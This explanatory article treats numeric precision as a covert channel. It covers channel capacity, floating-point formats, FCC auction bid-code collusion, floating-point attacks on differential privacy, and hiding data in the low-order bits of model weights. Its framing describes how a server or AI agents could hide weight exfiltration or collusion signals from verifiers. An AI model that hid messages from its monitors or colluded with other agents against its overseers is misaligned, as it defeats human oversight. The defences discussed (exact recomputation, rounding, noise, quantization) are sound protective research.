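# Numeric precision as a covert channel for AI exfiltration and collusion

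## How many bits a number can hide

Numeric precision is the number of digits, decimal or binary, with which a computer stores or reports a value. Many values have more digits than their users need. Whoever controls the extra digits can encode a message in them, and the value still looks ordinary and remains usable. Computer scientists call this a covert channel, meaning a path that carries information though nobody intended it to. Steganography means hiding a message in ordinary-looking data so that nobody notices it.

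Artificial intelligence (AI) systems handle many numbers, and the spare digits in those numbers can hide data for two kinds of misuse. The first is exfiltration, which means moving protected data out of the place where its owner keeps it. The data at stake are mostly a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its owner. The second is collusion, in which AI agents (programs that use a model to act on someone's behalf) secretly coordinate against the interests of the people they work for or who oversee them.

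A covert channel has a sender, who controls some of the digits, and a receiver, who knows how to read them. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), the sender is an attacker who has taken over the server that runs a model, and the receiver is an outside accomplice who reads the model's answers. A trusted verifier tries to catch them by inspecting the output and may recompute it. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026), rival states have agreed to restrain AI development, and the verifier is an outside inspector who re-runs some of the computations that the owner of the machines claims to have performed.

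### Counting the spare bits

Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) measures information by the number of messages a sender could have chosen. A choice among M equally likely messages carries log₂ M bits, so a choice between two carries one bit and a choice among four carries two. A decimal digit has ten possible values, so it can carry about 3⅓ bits.

Suppose a program rates online comments for rudeness on a scale from 0 to 1 and prints four decimals. Each score has 10,001 possible values, so it can convey up to log₂ 10,001, or 13.3 bits. If the website buying these ratings only sorts comments into eleven grades (0.0, 0.1, ..., 1.0), identifying a grade takes only 3.5 bits, which leaves about ten spare. For example, the 1,000 scores from 0.6500 to 0.7499 all round to 0.7, so a sender who picks freely among them can convey log₂ 1,000, or just under ten bits, without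 changing the grade. That is enough to encode two letters of the alphabet. The two end grades offer less capacity because only about 500 values round to each.

This count treats all values as equally likely. When they are not, the right measure is entropy, the average unpredictability of an outcome in bits. For outcomes with probabilities pᵢ, the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. It is highest, at log₂ n, when all n outcomes are equally likely, and zero only when one outcome is certain. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit per toss, while a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has 0.08 bits.

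A channel's capacity is the most hidden information it can carry reliably, in bits per number, per word or per day. In *Covert Channels*, a paper from the US Naval Research Laboratory, Moskowitz and Kang (1994) define the information that gets through as the entropy of the sender's input minus the uncertainty about that input that remains after the receiver has seen the output. Capacity is the largest difference the sender can reach by varying how often each symbol is sent. Without noise, no uncertainty remains, so the capacity per number is the logarithm of the number of values the sender can use.

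### How computers store numbers

Inside a computer, the spare digits are binary. Most numbers in an AI model are floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign. The exponent bits give the power of two just below the value, and the fraction bits (also called the mantissa) show where the value lies between that power and the next. The last fraction bits are called the low-order bits, and changing them alters the value least.

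*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the 32-bit format FP32 with two 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16. The 8-bit format FP8 has two layouts, E4M3 and E5M2, named for their numbers of exponent and mantissa bits. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022) recommends E4M3 for weights and activations (the intermediate values of a model's computation) and E5M2 for gradients (used to update the weights during training).

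| Format | Sign bits | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Values from 1 up to 2 | Gap between neighbours just above 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 | 8 | 23 | 8,388,608 | 0.00003 |
| FP16 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 0.25 |
| BF16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 128 | 2 |
| FP8 E4M3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 32 |
| FP8 E5M2 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 64 |

BF16 is in effect FP32 without its last 16 fraction bits, so an FP32 number whose user needs only BF16 precision has 16 spare bits. A sender can write anything in those bits and change the value by less than one part in 128. An FP8 number can carry at most eight bits, even if the sender controls all of it, including the sign and exponent. FP8 formats also have a smaller range. *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of number formats, lists the largest value as 448 in E4M3 and 57,344 in E5M2.

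Short fractions force rounding. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, FP32 stores 1.00012 to within 0.00000005, while FP16 and BF16 both round it to exactly 1. Rounding also makes the result of an addition depend on its order. Between 256 and 512, BF16 can store only even numbers, so the exact sum of 256 and 1, which is 257, lies halfway between 256 and 258. The standard rule for ties picks the neighbour whose last fraction bit is zero, in this case 256. Adding another 1 gives 256 again, so (256 + 1) + 1 = 256. Adding the two ones first gives 2, and 256 + (1 + 1) = 258, which BF16 stores exactly.

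The effect also occurs with small numbers. Yuan and colleagues add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. In BF16, the sum is the next representable number above 1 if the two small numbers are added first, and exactly 1 if they are added to 1.0 one at a time. FP32 gives the same sum both ways, though order does change its sum for 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2. An AI model adds up long rows of products for almost every value it computes. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that the graphics processors (GPUs) that do this work group the additions differently from one chip design to another. Two honest runs of the same model can therefore differ in their last digits.

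### From scores to words

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then gives token i a probability of exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j, where z is a token's logit and T is a setting called the temperature. The higher the temperature, the more even the probabilities. For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities at temperature 1 are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the entropy of the choice is 1.2 bits. At temperature 0.5, the probability of the most likely token rises to 0.867 and the entropy falls to 0.64 bits.

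Sampling then draws one token according to these odds. In one common method, which Rinberg and colleagues describe, the program draws a number u between 0 and 1, adds up the probabilities in order and stops at the first token where the running total exceeds u. In the example, u = 0.70 yields the second token, where the total rises from 0.665 to 0.910. Other software adds random noise to the logarithm of each probability and takes the token with the highest result, which produces the same odds. In both methods, a formula generates the random numbers from a starting value called the seed, so the same seed always produces the same numbers.

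How unpredictable the text is to an ordinary reader depends on the prompt and the temperature. Someone with the weights, the prompt and the seed can predict it almost completely, with exceptions caused by rounding. If the random draw u falls very close to the border between two tokens, a difference in the last digits of a probability can change which one is picked. Greedy decoding skips the random draw and always takes the most probable token, but rounding can still change its choice when two tokens are nearly tied. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, a model in BF16 gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run with the same question, it gave them 46.64% and 46.65%, and the two answers differed from that word on.

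### What the sender can choose

Precision sets only an upper limit on the size of a hidden message. To hide anything, the sender must be able to choose among values that the verifier would accept. Suppose the verifier recomputes the rudeness score with the same program and comment and gets 0.7316. If honest computations always agree to the last digit, any other score exposes the sender, so the score can hide nothing even though the scale has 10,001 values. Adding more decimals would not change this. But if rounding differences force the verifier to tolerate a deviation of 0.0002 in either direction, the sender can choose among five values, from 0.7314 to 0.7318, and hide up to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits.

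Rinberg and colleagues use Shannon's work to prove that no steganographic scheme can always deliver its message correctly if the message's entropy exceeds that of the output carrying it, rounded up to a whole bit. Against a verifier, the relevant entropy is the output's remaining entropy once the verifier knows the weights, the prompt and the seed, which is zero if these determine the output completely.

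The same reasoning appears in Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), which describes a hypothetical program that processes a customer's confidential data and passes some of it to the program's owner through the amount of the bill. Lampson classed the bill as a legitimate channel and kept the word "covert" for side effects, such as the load a program places on a computer; the wider definition of a covert channel covers both. He estimated that restricting the bill's format would cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". The leak falls to zero only if the customer determines the bill, for instance by computing it from the vendor's published specifications, because the program then chooses none of the digits, however many there are.

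Cankaya applies the same test to GPU arithmetic. In his account, steganography relies on "unverifiable degrees of freedom", and rounding noise gives a sender plausible deniability for small deviations. Once the verifier can reproduce an output bit for bit, any deviation fails the check, and the sender can no longer blame rounding noise.

The argument holds only if the verifier has the true inputs and the sender was not free to choose them. A sender who chooses the seed can hide bits in that choice instead of in the digits, and an exact recomputation would still confirm the result. Recomputation also checks only the content of the output. A server could still signal through when it answers, a possibility that Rinberg and colleagues exclude by assumption.

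### Rounding and noise

When a defender can't recompute numbers exactly, they can round them, which leaves the sender fewer distinguishable values to choose from, or add noise, which obscures the sender's choice. Dropping a decimal place removes up to 3.3 bits of capacity per number, and dropping a binary digit removes up to one. With one decimal place instead of four, the capacity of the rudeness score falls from 13.3 bits to 3.5. Quantization, which stores or reports numbers on a coarser grid with fewer bits each, has the same effect on weights. Going from BF16 to FP8 halves the maximum capacity of each number.

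How far a defender can round a number depends on how much precision honest users need. *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens* (Fisk et al., 2003) introduced the term Minimal Requisite Fidelity for a level of detail that users still accept and that destroys covert messages. The paper separates data with strict rules, such as the control fields of internet traffic, from data such as images, where human perception sets the limit. Where the rules are strict, a filter can remove certain hidden channels completely. The rudeness score resembles a control field, since the website's operator knows how many grades it uses. Weights have no such specification, so a defender has to measure how well the model still works after rounding to each coarser grid.

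Even after rounding, a sender can hide some information in scores near the border between two grades. A true score of 0.6480 rounds to 0.6, but a sender who can shift scores by 0.01 can push it past 0.65 and produce a 0.7. If scores are spread evenly over the scale, one in five is within 0.01 of a border. A sender willing to give plainly wrong grades can still use all 3.5 bits, but users may notice the errors.

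Noise also lowers capacity. Let S be the average square of the sender's changes to the numbers, and N the average square of the noise. Shannon proved that when the noise follows a bell curve, the capacity is ½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits per number, which is above zero whenever the sender has any effect. (His formula gives bits per second for a signal of bandwidth W. Describing that signal takes 2W numbers a second, so the capacity per number has a factor of ½.) Changes ten times the size of the noise can carry 3.3 bits per number, and changes of equal size can carry half a bit. At a tenth of the size, the capacity is 0.007 bits per number, or one bit for every 139 numbers.

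Repetition recovers part of the loss. If the sender makes the same change to n numbers and the receiver averages them, the noise shrinks by a factor of √n while the change stays the same. With changes a tenth the size of the noise, a single yes-or-no signal needs about 540 repetitions for a 1% error rate. For long messages, the sender can use error-correcting codes, which spread the message over many numbers and come close to the limit of 139 numbers per bit. Lampson had already warned that coding can carry a message reliably through noise however small the sender's effect, although the data rate may be very low.

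Under standard assumptions, a sender who knows the honest value in advance can hide as much in the reported number as if the receiver also knew that value and could subtract it. *Writing on a Dirty Paper in the presence of Jamming* (2014) restates the underlying result, by the information theorist Max Costa, that a random value known to the sender in advance does not reduce capacity. Only noise that the sender cannot foresee reduces it.

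For that reason, a trusted party has to apply the noise after the sender has finished. A sender who draws the noise can replace it with a well-encrypted message, which looks like random digits to anyone without the key. A trusted party also has to do the rounding, because a sender who rounds can choose which grid value to report. Moskowitz and Kang follow this rule in a device they call the pump, which passes messages from a less secret computer system to a more secret one and sends back receipts. The pump adds random delays to the receipts because their timing could otherwise leak secrets.

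The noise also slows down honest users. Moskowitz and Kang analyse a database in which every user must approve an update, so one corrupt user can signal to an accomplice by refusing. If there are 15 users and each refuses at random one time in ten, the paper's formulas give a capacity of about 0.15 bits per vote, down from one bit without the noise. An honest update then takes nearly five attempts on average.

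### Trillions of bits, or one

The harm a given capacity allows depends on the length of the message. Rinberg and colleagues use the example of a one-terabyte model, which is 8 trillion bits. At ten spare bits per score, a thief would need 800 billion scores to move it, which would take about 2,200 years on a service that issued a million scores a day. With noise ten times the size of the sender's changes, the thief would need about 1,100 trillion scores. Rinberg and colleagues also point out that a model leaked over months or years may have lost its value by the time the leak is complete. A defender of weights can therefore tolerate some leakage if it is slow.

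Defenders have no comparable safety margin against collusion, because two agents that already share a plan may need only one bit, a yes or a no, to start it. One unprotected score can carry that bit, and about 540 scores can carry it under the same noise that makes the theft infeasible.

Moskowitz and Kang showed that a channel with zero capacity can still leak a short message. In their example, the first symbol takes one clock tick to send, and each later symbol takes twice as long as the one before. The long-run rate falls towards zero, so the capacity is zero by the usual definition, but a four-bit message still arrives without error in 15 ticks. They proposed supplementing capacity with a "small message criterion", which sets the tolerable leak by the message's length in bits, the time it takes and the fidelity with which it arrives.

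## Signals in trailing digits and low bits before AI, 1973 to 2012

Security researchers had to decide how much leakage to tolerate long before there were AI models to steal. Lampson's 1973 note described a program that leaks a customer's data through its bill, and called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem. The simplest solution is total isolation, which forbids the program to call any other program, but Lampson found this impractical. He also showed that even harmless-looking requests to the operating system can leak data. For example, one program can send a signal by opening a file, and another can read it by testing whether the file is free. The operating system could mask signals in the computer's load by slowing programs down or adding pointless disk reads, but Lampson warned that this might be very inefficient. For customers who can accept some leakage, he suggested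 the less demanding option of limiting the channel's capacity.

The US Defense Department made this standard practice in its criteria for evaluating secure computers, nicknamed the Orange Book for the colour of the cover, which judged covert channels by their bandwidth in bits per second. *The Rainbow Books*, from the National Computer Security Center, dates the Orange Book's first edition to August 1983 and its adoption as a department standard to December 1985. The Orange Book classed any channel above 100 bits per second as high-bandwidth, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It accepted channels below one bit per second in most settings, given the burden of narrowing them further, and recommended that systems be able to log the use of any channel faster than one bit every ten seconds. At one bit per second, leaking the one-terabyte model from the previous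 section would take about 250,000 years, while leaking a 56-bit key for DES, the US government's standard cipher at the time, would take less than a minute.

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, described what he called a subliminal channel, a way to hide information in messages even when an overseer reads every one. In *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (1984), two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape, and the warden will carry their messages only if he can read them. The prisoners fear that he will forge messages, so he lets them attach a code to each one that proves who wrote it. If every message has two valid codes, the prisoners can send a hidden bit by choosing between them.

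### Market numbers in auction bids

In the 1990s, companies were similarly free to choose the last digits of their bids at government auctions. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the US airwaves, began to auction radio licences in 1994. Its auction of frequency blocks D, E and F ran from August 1996 to January 1997 and offered one licence per block in each of 493 numbered markets, for a total of 1,479 licences. Every licence stayed open to bidding until a round passed with no new bid on any of them. After each round, the FCC published all bids with the bidders' names. A bid could be any whole number of dollars above a minimum, which was typically 5% to 15% higher than the standing bid.

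Many bids ran to hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, so a bidder could set the last three digits to anything for at most $999. Three digits can carry just under ten bits, and identifying one of 493 markets takes 8.9 bits. Marshall and Marx (2009), in *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion*, explain that the designers overlooked this because a bidder who competes honestly has no use for those digits, and because they were not focused on deterring collusion. The companies didn't have to agree on a code beforehand because they could use the FCC's market numbers.

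*Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) reconstructs a contest between two companies, USWest and McLeod, for the D-block licence in Rochester, Minnesota, which was market number 378. The table lists the relevant bids in dollars.

| Round | Rochester (378) | Waterloo, Iowa | Marshalltown, Iowa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | | McLeod 287,000 | McLeod 56,000 |
| 58 | McLeod 795,000 | | |
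| 59 | USWest 875,000 | USWest 313,378 | |
| 60 | | McLeod 345,000 | |
| 62 | McLeod 963,000 | | |
| 64 | USWest 1,059,000 | | USWest 62,378 |
| 65 | | | McLeod 69,000 |

In round 59, USWest outbid McLeod in Rochester and in Waterloo, where McLeod had held the high bid for 35 rounds. USWest's Waterloo bid ended in 378, Rochester's market number, so McLeod could tell that it was retaliation for bidding on Rochester. To win Waterloo back, McLeod had to bid $58,000 more than before. When McLeod bid on Rochester again, USWest outbid it in Marshalltown with another bid ending in 378. McLeod took Marshalltown back but gave up on Rochester, and USWest won the Rochester licence.

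A market number at the end of a bid proves little on its own, because almost half of all three-digit endings match one of the 493 markets and some companies used endings as signatures. NorthCoast ended many bids with 011. In earlier auctions, the telephone company GTE had ended its bids with 483, which spells its name on a telephone keypad. Cramton and Schwartz therefore looked for a motive as well as a matching number. Their program searched the auction's 23,157 bids for bidders who had just lost a licence to a rival and then outbid that rival in a market where they had shown no recent interest.

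After checking the candidates by hand, they counted 37 bouts of retaliation. Bidders used coded digits in 23 bouts and won the licence they wanted in 12 of those. In the other 14, bidders retaliated without a code and won seven times. The code made no visible difference to the success rate, although the numbers are small.

Six of the 153 registered bidders retaliated regularly, with or without codes. They won 476 licences, which covered about 40% of the available spectrum by population. On the D and E blocks they paid about $2.50 per inhabitant of the markets they won, while the other bidders paid $4.34. On the F block, which the FCC had reserved for smaller firms and where competition was stiffer, the two groups paid almost the same. Part of the gap comes from Sprint, which did not signal and paid $6.16, and without it the average for the other bidders falls to $3.58. After adjusting for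 Sprint and market features, Cramton and Schwartz still find that the six paid $1.36 less per inhabitant on D and E.

That is a correlation among six companies, which may have differed from their rivals in other ways. The licences won directly through retaliation sold for nearly as much as comparable ones. Cramton and Schwartz estimate the shortfall at $12 million to $18 million, in an auction that raised more than $2 billion. They suspect most of the damage was indirect, because rivals who feared retaliation may have stayed out of some markets.

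Whether the receivers understood the codes became a legal question. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Omnipoint Corp.; United States v. 21st Century Bidding Corp* (1998) describes how Omnipoint bid $513,444 for Lancaster, Pennsylvania, and $67,444 for Salisbury, Maryland. Both bids ended in 444, the number for Toledo, Ohio, where Omnipoint was bidding against NextWave, a competitor that also wanted the Lancaster and Salisbury licences. According to the department, NextWave understood the bids as an offer and stopped bidding on Toledo, although it would have paid more for that licence than Omnipoint did. Omnipoint then left Lancaster and Salisbury to NextWave.

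In November 1998 the government sued Omnipoint and two other bidders, Mercury and 21st Century Bidding, over such codes. All three settled, and the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Settles PCS Bid-Rigging Cases* (1998) reports that they neither admitted nor denied guilt. The settlements prohibited them from including in a price any number or code that identifies a licence.

The FCC had less success when it tried to fine Mercury $650,000, or $50,000 for each of 13 signals. Mercury's lawyer objected that many other bidders had done the same thing, RCR Wireless reported in *Mercury to Fight $650,000 Fine From FCC in Bid-Signaling Case*. The FCC later dropped the fine because it had not given bidders enough notice, according to the slides *Collusive Bidding Lessons from the FCC Spectrum Auctions*.

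### Nine permitted bids

The FCC also changed the auction software so that bidders could no longer choose the digits. From its sixteenth auction on, they picked each bid from a menu, a system called click-box bidding. Bajari and Yeo (2008), in *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*, describe a menu of nine amounts, which were the minimum acceptable bid and that bid multiplied by 1.1, 1.2 and so on. A choice among nine amounts carries at most log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, roughly a third of what three free digits can carry. Two bids allow only 81 combinations, so a bidder would need three to name one of 493 markets.

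Signals also became expensive. The digits 378 added only $378 to USWest's bid, but on a menu that starts at $300,000, choosing the second box instead of the first adds $30,000. Honest bidders lost little. They could no longer fine-tune their prices, but the menu also kept them from typing an extra zero by mistake, as several had done under the old system.

Bajari and Yeo compared four large auctions held under different rules.

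| Auction | Amounts allowed per bid | Bidders' names published during the auction | Bids above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| C block, 1995–96 | Any | Yes | 48.7% |
| Auction 35, 2000–01 | 9 | Yes | 1.1% |
| AWS-1, 2006 | 9 | Yes | 1.5% |
| 700 MHz, 2008 | 1 or 3 | No | 0.03% |

With menus, nearly all bidders chose the minimum. In Auction 35, the bid amounts had an entropy of at most 0.12 bits per choice, far below the 3.2 bits that the menu allowed, so anyone who chose higher amounts to send a message would have stood out. Bajari and Yeo caution that the auctions differed in more than their rules. The C block auction attracted many small firms and had no minimum opening bids, and the industry changed a good deal between 1995 and 2008. They also stress that their statistics cannot prove collusion.

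The menu did not restrict the choice of market. In the AWS-1 auction, T-Mobile held the high bid for Hawaii from round 55 until a smaller company, Cavalier Wireless, outbid it. In round 117, T-Mobile took Hawaii back and also bid on Columbia, Missouri, where Cavalier had been the high bidder since round 62. It was T-Mobile's only bid on Columbia. Cavalier retook Columbia in the next round and never bid on Hawaii again. The auction offered 1,122 licences, so the choice of one can carry up to 10.1 bits, slightly more than three free digits. But the sender risks winning a licence it doesn't want.

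For the 700 MHz auction in 2008, the FCC hid bidders' names until the end, which made it hard for bidders to know whom to punish. Under their strictest definition of retaliation, Bajari and Yeo found 17 bouts in that auction and 38 in AWS-1, although the 700 MHz auction had more than twice as many bids. Because names were hidden in the 700 MHz auction, some of its 17 bouts were probably coincidences, and some of the 38 in AWS-1 may have been too. Anonymity also had a drawback for honest bidders. Smaller firms such as MetroPCS argued that they needed to know who else was bidding to reassure their lenders about a licence's value.

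### Noise with gaps

The auction bidders chose their digits on purpose. Mironov (2012), in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, showed that low-order bits can also give away a secret when nobody intends to send one. Differential privacy is a way to publish statistics about a database while concealing whether any particular person is in it. A program computes the true answer, adds random noise and publishes the result. Let D and D′ be two databases that differ in one person's record. The program is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

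Pr[output in S, given D] ≤ e^ε × Pr[output in S, given D′].

The smaller ε is, the less an observer can learn from an output about which database produced it. The definition also implies that every output possible with one database must be possible with the other, because an output possible with only one would rule out the other.

The standard noise follows the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. Its scale λ is the largest change one person can make to the answer, divided by ε. One person changes a count by at most 1, so an ε of 0.1 requires a λ of 10. To produce the noise, a program draws a random number U between 0 and 1, computes −λ ln U and gives the result a random sign. The proof that this protects privacy assumes real numbers with infinitely many digits.

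A toy example shows how finite precision can reveal the true count. Suppose the count is either 0 or 1, and a computer that keeps one decimal can draw only ten values of U: 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. With λ = 1, the noise can only be 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2, 1.6 or 2.3, with either sign. If the computer publishes 0.7, the true count must be 0, because a count of 1 would need noise of −0.3. If it publishes 0.8, the true count must be 1, because a count of 0 would need noise of 0.8. Only five outputs (−0.2, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.2) are possible with both counts, and they come up a quarter of the time, so a single published number reveals the true count the other three quarters of the time.

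Real computers have similar gaps on a much finer scale. Mironov studied 64-bit floating-point numbers, which have 52 fraction bits. Many random number generators produce only evenly spaced values of U. The logarithm spreads them unevenly, so some floating-point numbers occur as noise for several values of U and others never occur. With λ = 3, the outputs 1.5 + 2 × 2⁻⁵² and 1.5 + 3 × 2⁻⁵² differ by about two parts in ten quadrillion, but the first can come from a true count of 1 and not 0, while the second can come from 0 and not 1.

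For values of λ up to 3, the chance that a single output would rule out one of the two counts was at least 35%, and it was close to 100% for small λ. Stronger noise did not remove the gaps, and with a λ of one million, an output still had an almost 40% chance of exposing whether the count was 100 or 101. If the two counts are equally likely beforehand, ideal noise of that size would leak less than a trillionth of a bit per answer, but the actual noise leaked about 0.4 bits.

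All four general-purpose systems for differential privacy that Mironov examined used this kind of noise. He tested the attack on one of them, PINQ, and reconstructed a database of 18,000 records with fewer than 1,000 queries. The queries' ε values totaled less than one millionth, so in theory the answers revealed almost nothing.

### Rounding after the noise

Mironov showed that rounding the noise before adding it can make the problem worse, even though the gaps appear only in the last bits. If the noise is always a multiple of 2⁻³² and two possible true answers differ by half that step, their outputs never coincide, and one output is enough to tell them apart. A noise generator that can reach every floating-point number does not solve the problem either, because the final addition also rounds. Adding noise to 1 gives coarser results between 0 and ½ than adding it to 0. With λ = 1, this difference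 alone exposes a true answer of 0 about one time in ten.

Mironov's solution, the snapping mechanism, rounds after adding the noise. It first clamps the true answer to the range from −B to B, replacing any value outside the range with the nearer limit. Then it adds the noise and rounds the sum to the nearest multiple of Λ, the smallest power of two that is at least λ. Finally, it clamps the result to the same range.

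On the toy computer, Λ is 1, so the mechanism rounds to whole numbers, with ties going up. This closes the gaps between outputs, but −2 can still come only from a count of 0, and 3 only from a count of 1. Clamping to the range from −1 to 1 removes these two revealing outputs. The outputs −1, 0 and 1 have probabilities of 25%, 45% and 30% if the count is 0, and 10%, 15% and 75% if it is 1. No output is more than three times as likely with one count as with the other, which is close to the limit with perfect noise, a factor of e, or about 2.7.

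On a real computer, each rounding step covers so many floating-point numbers that the gaps barely affect the probabilities. Mironov proved that the mechanism achieves an ε of 1/λ + 2⁻⁴⁹B/λ, where 1/λ is the value for ideal noise on a count. With λ = 10 and B = 1,000,000, the second term adds less than a billionth. The proof requires a random number generator that can produce every floating-point number between 0 and 1, and a correctly rounded logarithm.

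The mechanism makes results somewhat less accurate. Rounding moves the result by at most Λ/2, which is always less than λ. Averaged over possible true answers, it raises the typical error (the standard deviation) by 2% to 8%, depending on how far λ lies below the next power of two. For a count with λ = 10, the published numbers are multiples of 16, so a true count of 100 might appear as 96 or 112. If B is 1,000, only 127 outputs are possible, and each can carry at most seven bits. Clamping adds more error if the true answer lies outside the range, because the mechanism then pulls it back to the limit.

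Snapping does not help if rounding errors have already distorted the answer itself. In another of Mironov's examples, a program adds up one large number, 2³⁰, and about a billion tiny negative ones of −2⁻²³ each. The tiny numbers correctly lower the total by 128. But if one person raises the large number by 1, the gaps between neighbouring floating-point numbers double, and rounding cancels each tiny subtraction. The total then rises by 129 instead of 1, so noise designed to hide a change of 1 is far too weak. A summation method that tracks rounding errors can counteract this.

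Later researchers looked for noise that avoids the flaw from the start. Mironov had noted that his attack does not work on programs that use whole numbers or a fixed number of decimals. *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* (2020) cites his result as a reason to draw bell-curve noise from the whole numbers, which a computer can represent exactly. Kalinin and Pagh keep continuous noise but round the published result, as Mironov did. Rounding after adding the noise cannot weaken the privacy guarantee, and their method needs fewer random bits.

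diffprivlib, a public software library, includes the snapping mechanism, but the problem did not disappear from other programs. In Tumult's *Tiny bits matter*, the privacy software company describes an audit of its own code and similar projects that turned up further attacks based on the precision of floating-point numbers.

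## Data hidden in model weights, 2017 to 2026

A file of model weights contains millions or billions of numbers, each with low-order bits, whereas a program for differential privacy publishes only a few numbers at a time. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) showed that a dishonest supplier of training software can use the weights to steal a customer's data.

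In their scenario, a company uses the supplier's code to train a model on private records. The code runs on an isolated machine and cannot contact the supplier, and the company tests the finished model before publishing it. The records can therefore leave only inside the model, which must still be accurate enough to pass the test.

The simplest method is to train the model normally and then overwrite the low-order bits of each weight with compressed, encrypted records. Two other methods work during training, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce a penalty for wrong answers. The supplier's code can add a second penalty that makes the weights rise and fall with the secret data, such as the brightness of successive pixels in an image. Or it can push each weight to be positive to encode a 1 and negative to encode a 0. Both additions resemble regularization, a routine penalty that discourages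 overly complex models, so a customer who reads the code may not notice anything odd.

The table shows what each method carried in a network of 460,000 weights that sorts small photographs into ten categories.

| Where the data are | Greyscale images carried | Average error per pixel (scale of 0 to 255) | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 low-order bits of each weight | about 1,000 | 0 | −0.14 |
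| Values of the weights | 455 | 29.9 | −1.80 |
| Signs of the weights | 56 | 3.5 | −0.58 |

The image count in the first row assumes that the 8.3 million hidden bits store images at eight bits per pixel. Compression would fit in more. In the second method, each weight represents one pixel, and the recovered images are recognizable but noisy. A weight's sign holds only one bit, so storing a pixel in signs takes eight weights.

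Text gave similar results. In a model of 2.6 million weights that sorts newsgroup posts by topic, the low-order bits stored 57 million bits of data, 70% of the training set in compressed form. Accuracy changed by between −0.11 and +0.02 points. The signs of the same weights had room for the first 100 words of 1,530 posts, but each word took 17 signs, and one wrong sign produced a different word. Only 56% to 71% of the recovered words appeared in the original posts.

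### How many bits a weight can spare

*Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) and *On the Steganographic Capacity of Selected Learning Models* (Agrawal, Jou and colleagues, 2023) measured more systematically how much data the low-order bits could hold. Both teams trained models to sort 15,356 malicious programs into ten families. They then overwrote the lowest bit of every weight with text from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, then the lowest two bits, and so on up to all 32, testing the model each time.

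Agrawal and colleagues measured how many of the 32 bits in each weight could be overwritten before accuracy fell by 1%, and found 19 to 27 across ten kinds of model. Zhang and colleagues reported 21 and 22 bits in two smaller networks and 24 in a 176-million-weight transformer, the design behind today's language models. Accuracy collapsed beyond these limits. One of the ten models tested by Agrawal and colleagues kept an accuracy of about 78% with 24 bits overwritten, lost four points at 25 bits and failed at 26.

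The limit is so sharp because of how FP32 stores numbers. Overwriting the lowest 20 of the 23 fraction bits leaves the sign, the exponent and three fraction bits intact, so the weight changes by less than one part in eight. Overwriting 24 bits also replaces the lowest exponent bit, which can multiply or divide the weight by almost four, and each further bit squares that factor.

If 20 of a weight's 32 bits are free, the model needs only the other 12. The spare capacity comes from the storage format, so smaller formats have less of it. BF16 lacks the last 16 bits of FP32, so a model with 19 to 27 free bits per weight in FP32 would have 3 to 11 in BF16. FP8 in its E4M3 layout has three fraction bits, the same number that remain after overwriting the last 20 bits of an FP32 number, so a model that needs all three has none to spare. A 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values.

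The figures also depend on the task. The transformer sorted programs into ten families without a mistake on the test set, and a model that finds its task this easy can tolerate a lot of damage to its weights. Agrawal and colleagues also tested InceptionV3, an image network already trained on photographs, after retraining its last layers for the new task. The retrained layers had 25 free bits per weight, but the older ones had 14, which would leave none in BF16. Mei and Stamp (2025), in *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks*, ran a similar test on nine networks with 8 to 138 million weights, using photographs from 1,000 categories. They found 18 to 24 free bits per weight, including 20 in InceptionV3. None of these results shows how much data could be hidden in a large language model in BF16.

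Even a small number of spare bits adds up. If a model with 70 billion weights has two spare bits in each, they hold 140 billion bits, or 17.5 GB. That is an eighth of the 140 GB that the model occupies in BF16, and enough for a second model with 8.75 billion weights in the same format. (A thief can also exploit the redundancy directly, by compressing the weights before stealing them.)

### Wiping the low bits

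The overwriting experiments also show how a defence would affect accuracy. Writing a book into the low-order bits erases whatever they held before, so a defender who fills the same bits with random digits loses no more accuracy than the attacker did. Song and colleagues suggested this defence but did not test it. Mei and Stamp instead set the bits to zero and then stored the weights with fewer bits, which changed the accuracy of the nine networks by −1.3 to +1.1 percentage points.

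Many users quantize models to save memory, which also wipes the low-order bits. In *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*, Wood and Stringer (2026), of the company Fuzzy Labs, compared three quantized versions of two language models, TinyLlama (1.1 billion weights) and Mistral 7B (about 7 billion), with the BF16 originals. They gave the models 500 sentences and checked at every position whether the original and the quantized version ranked the same tokens highest.

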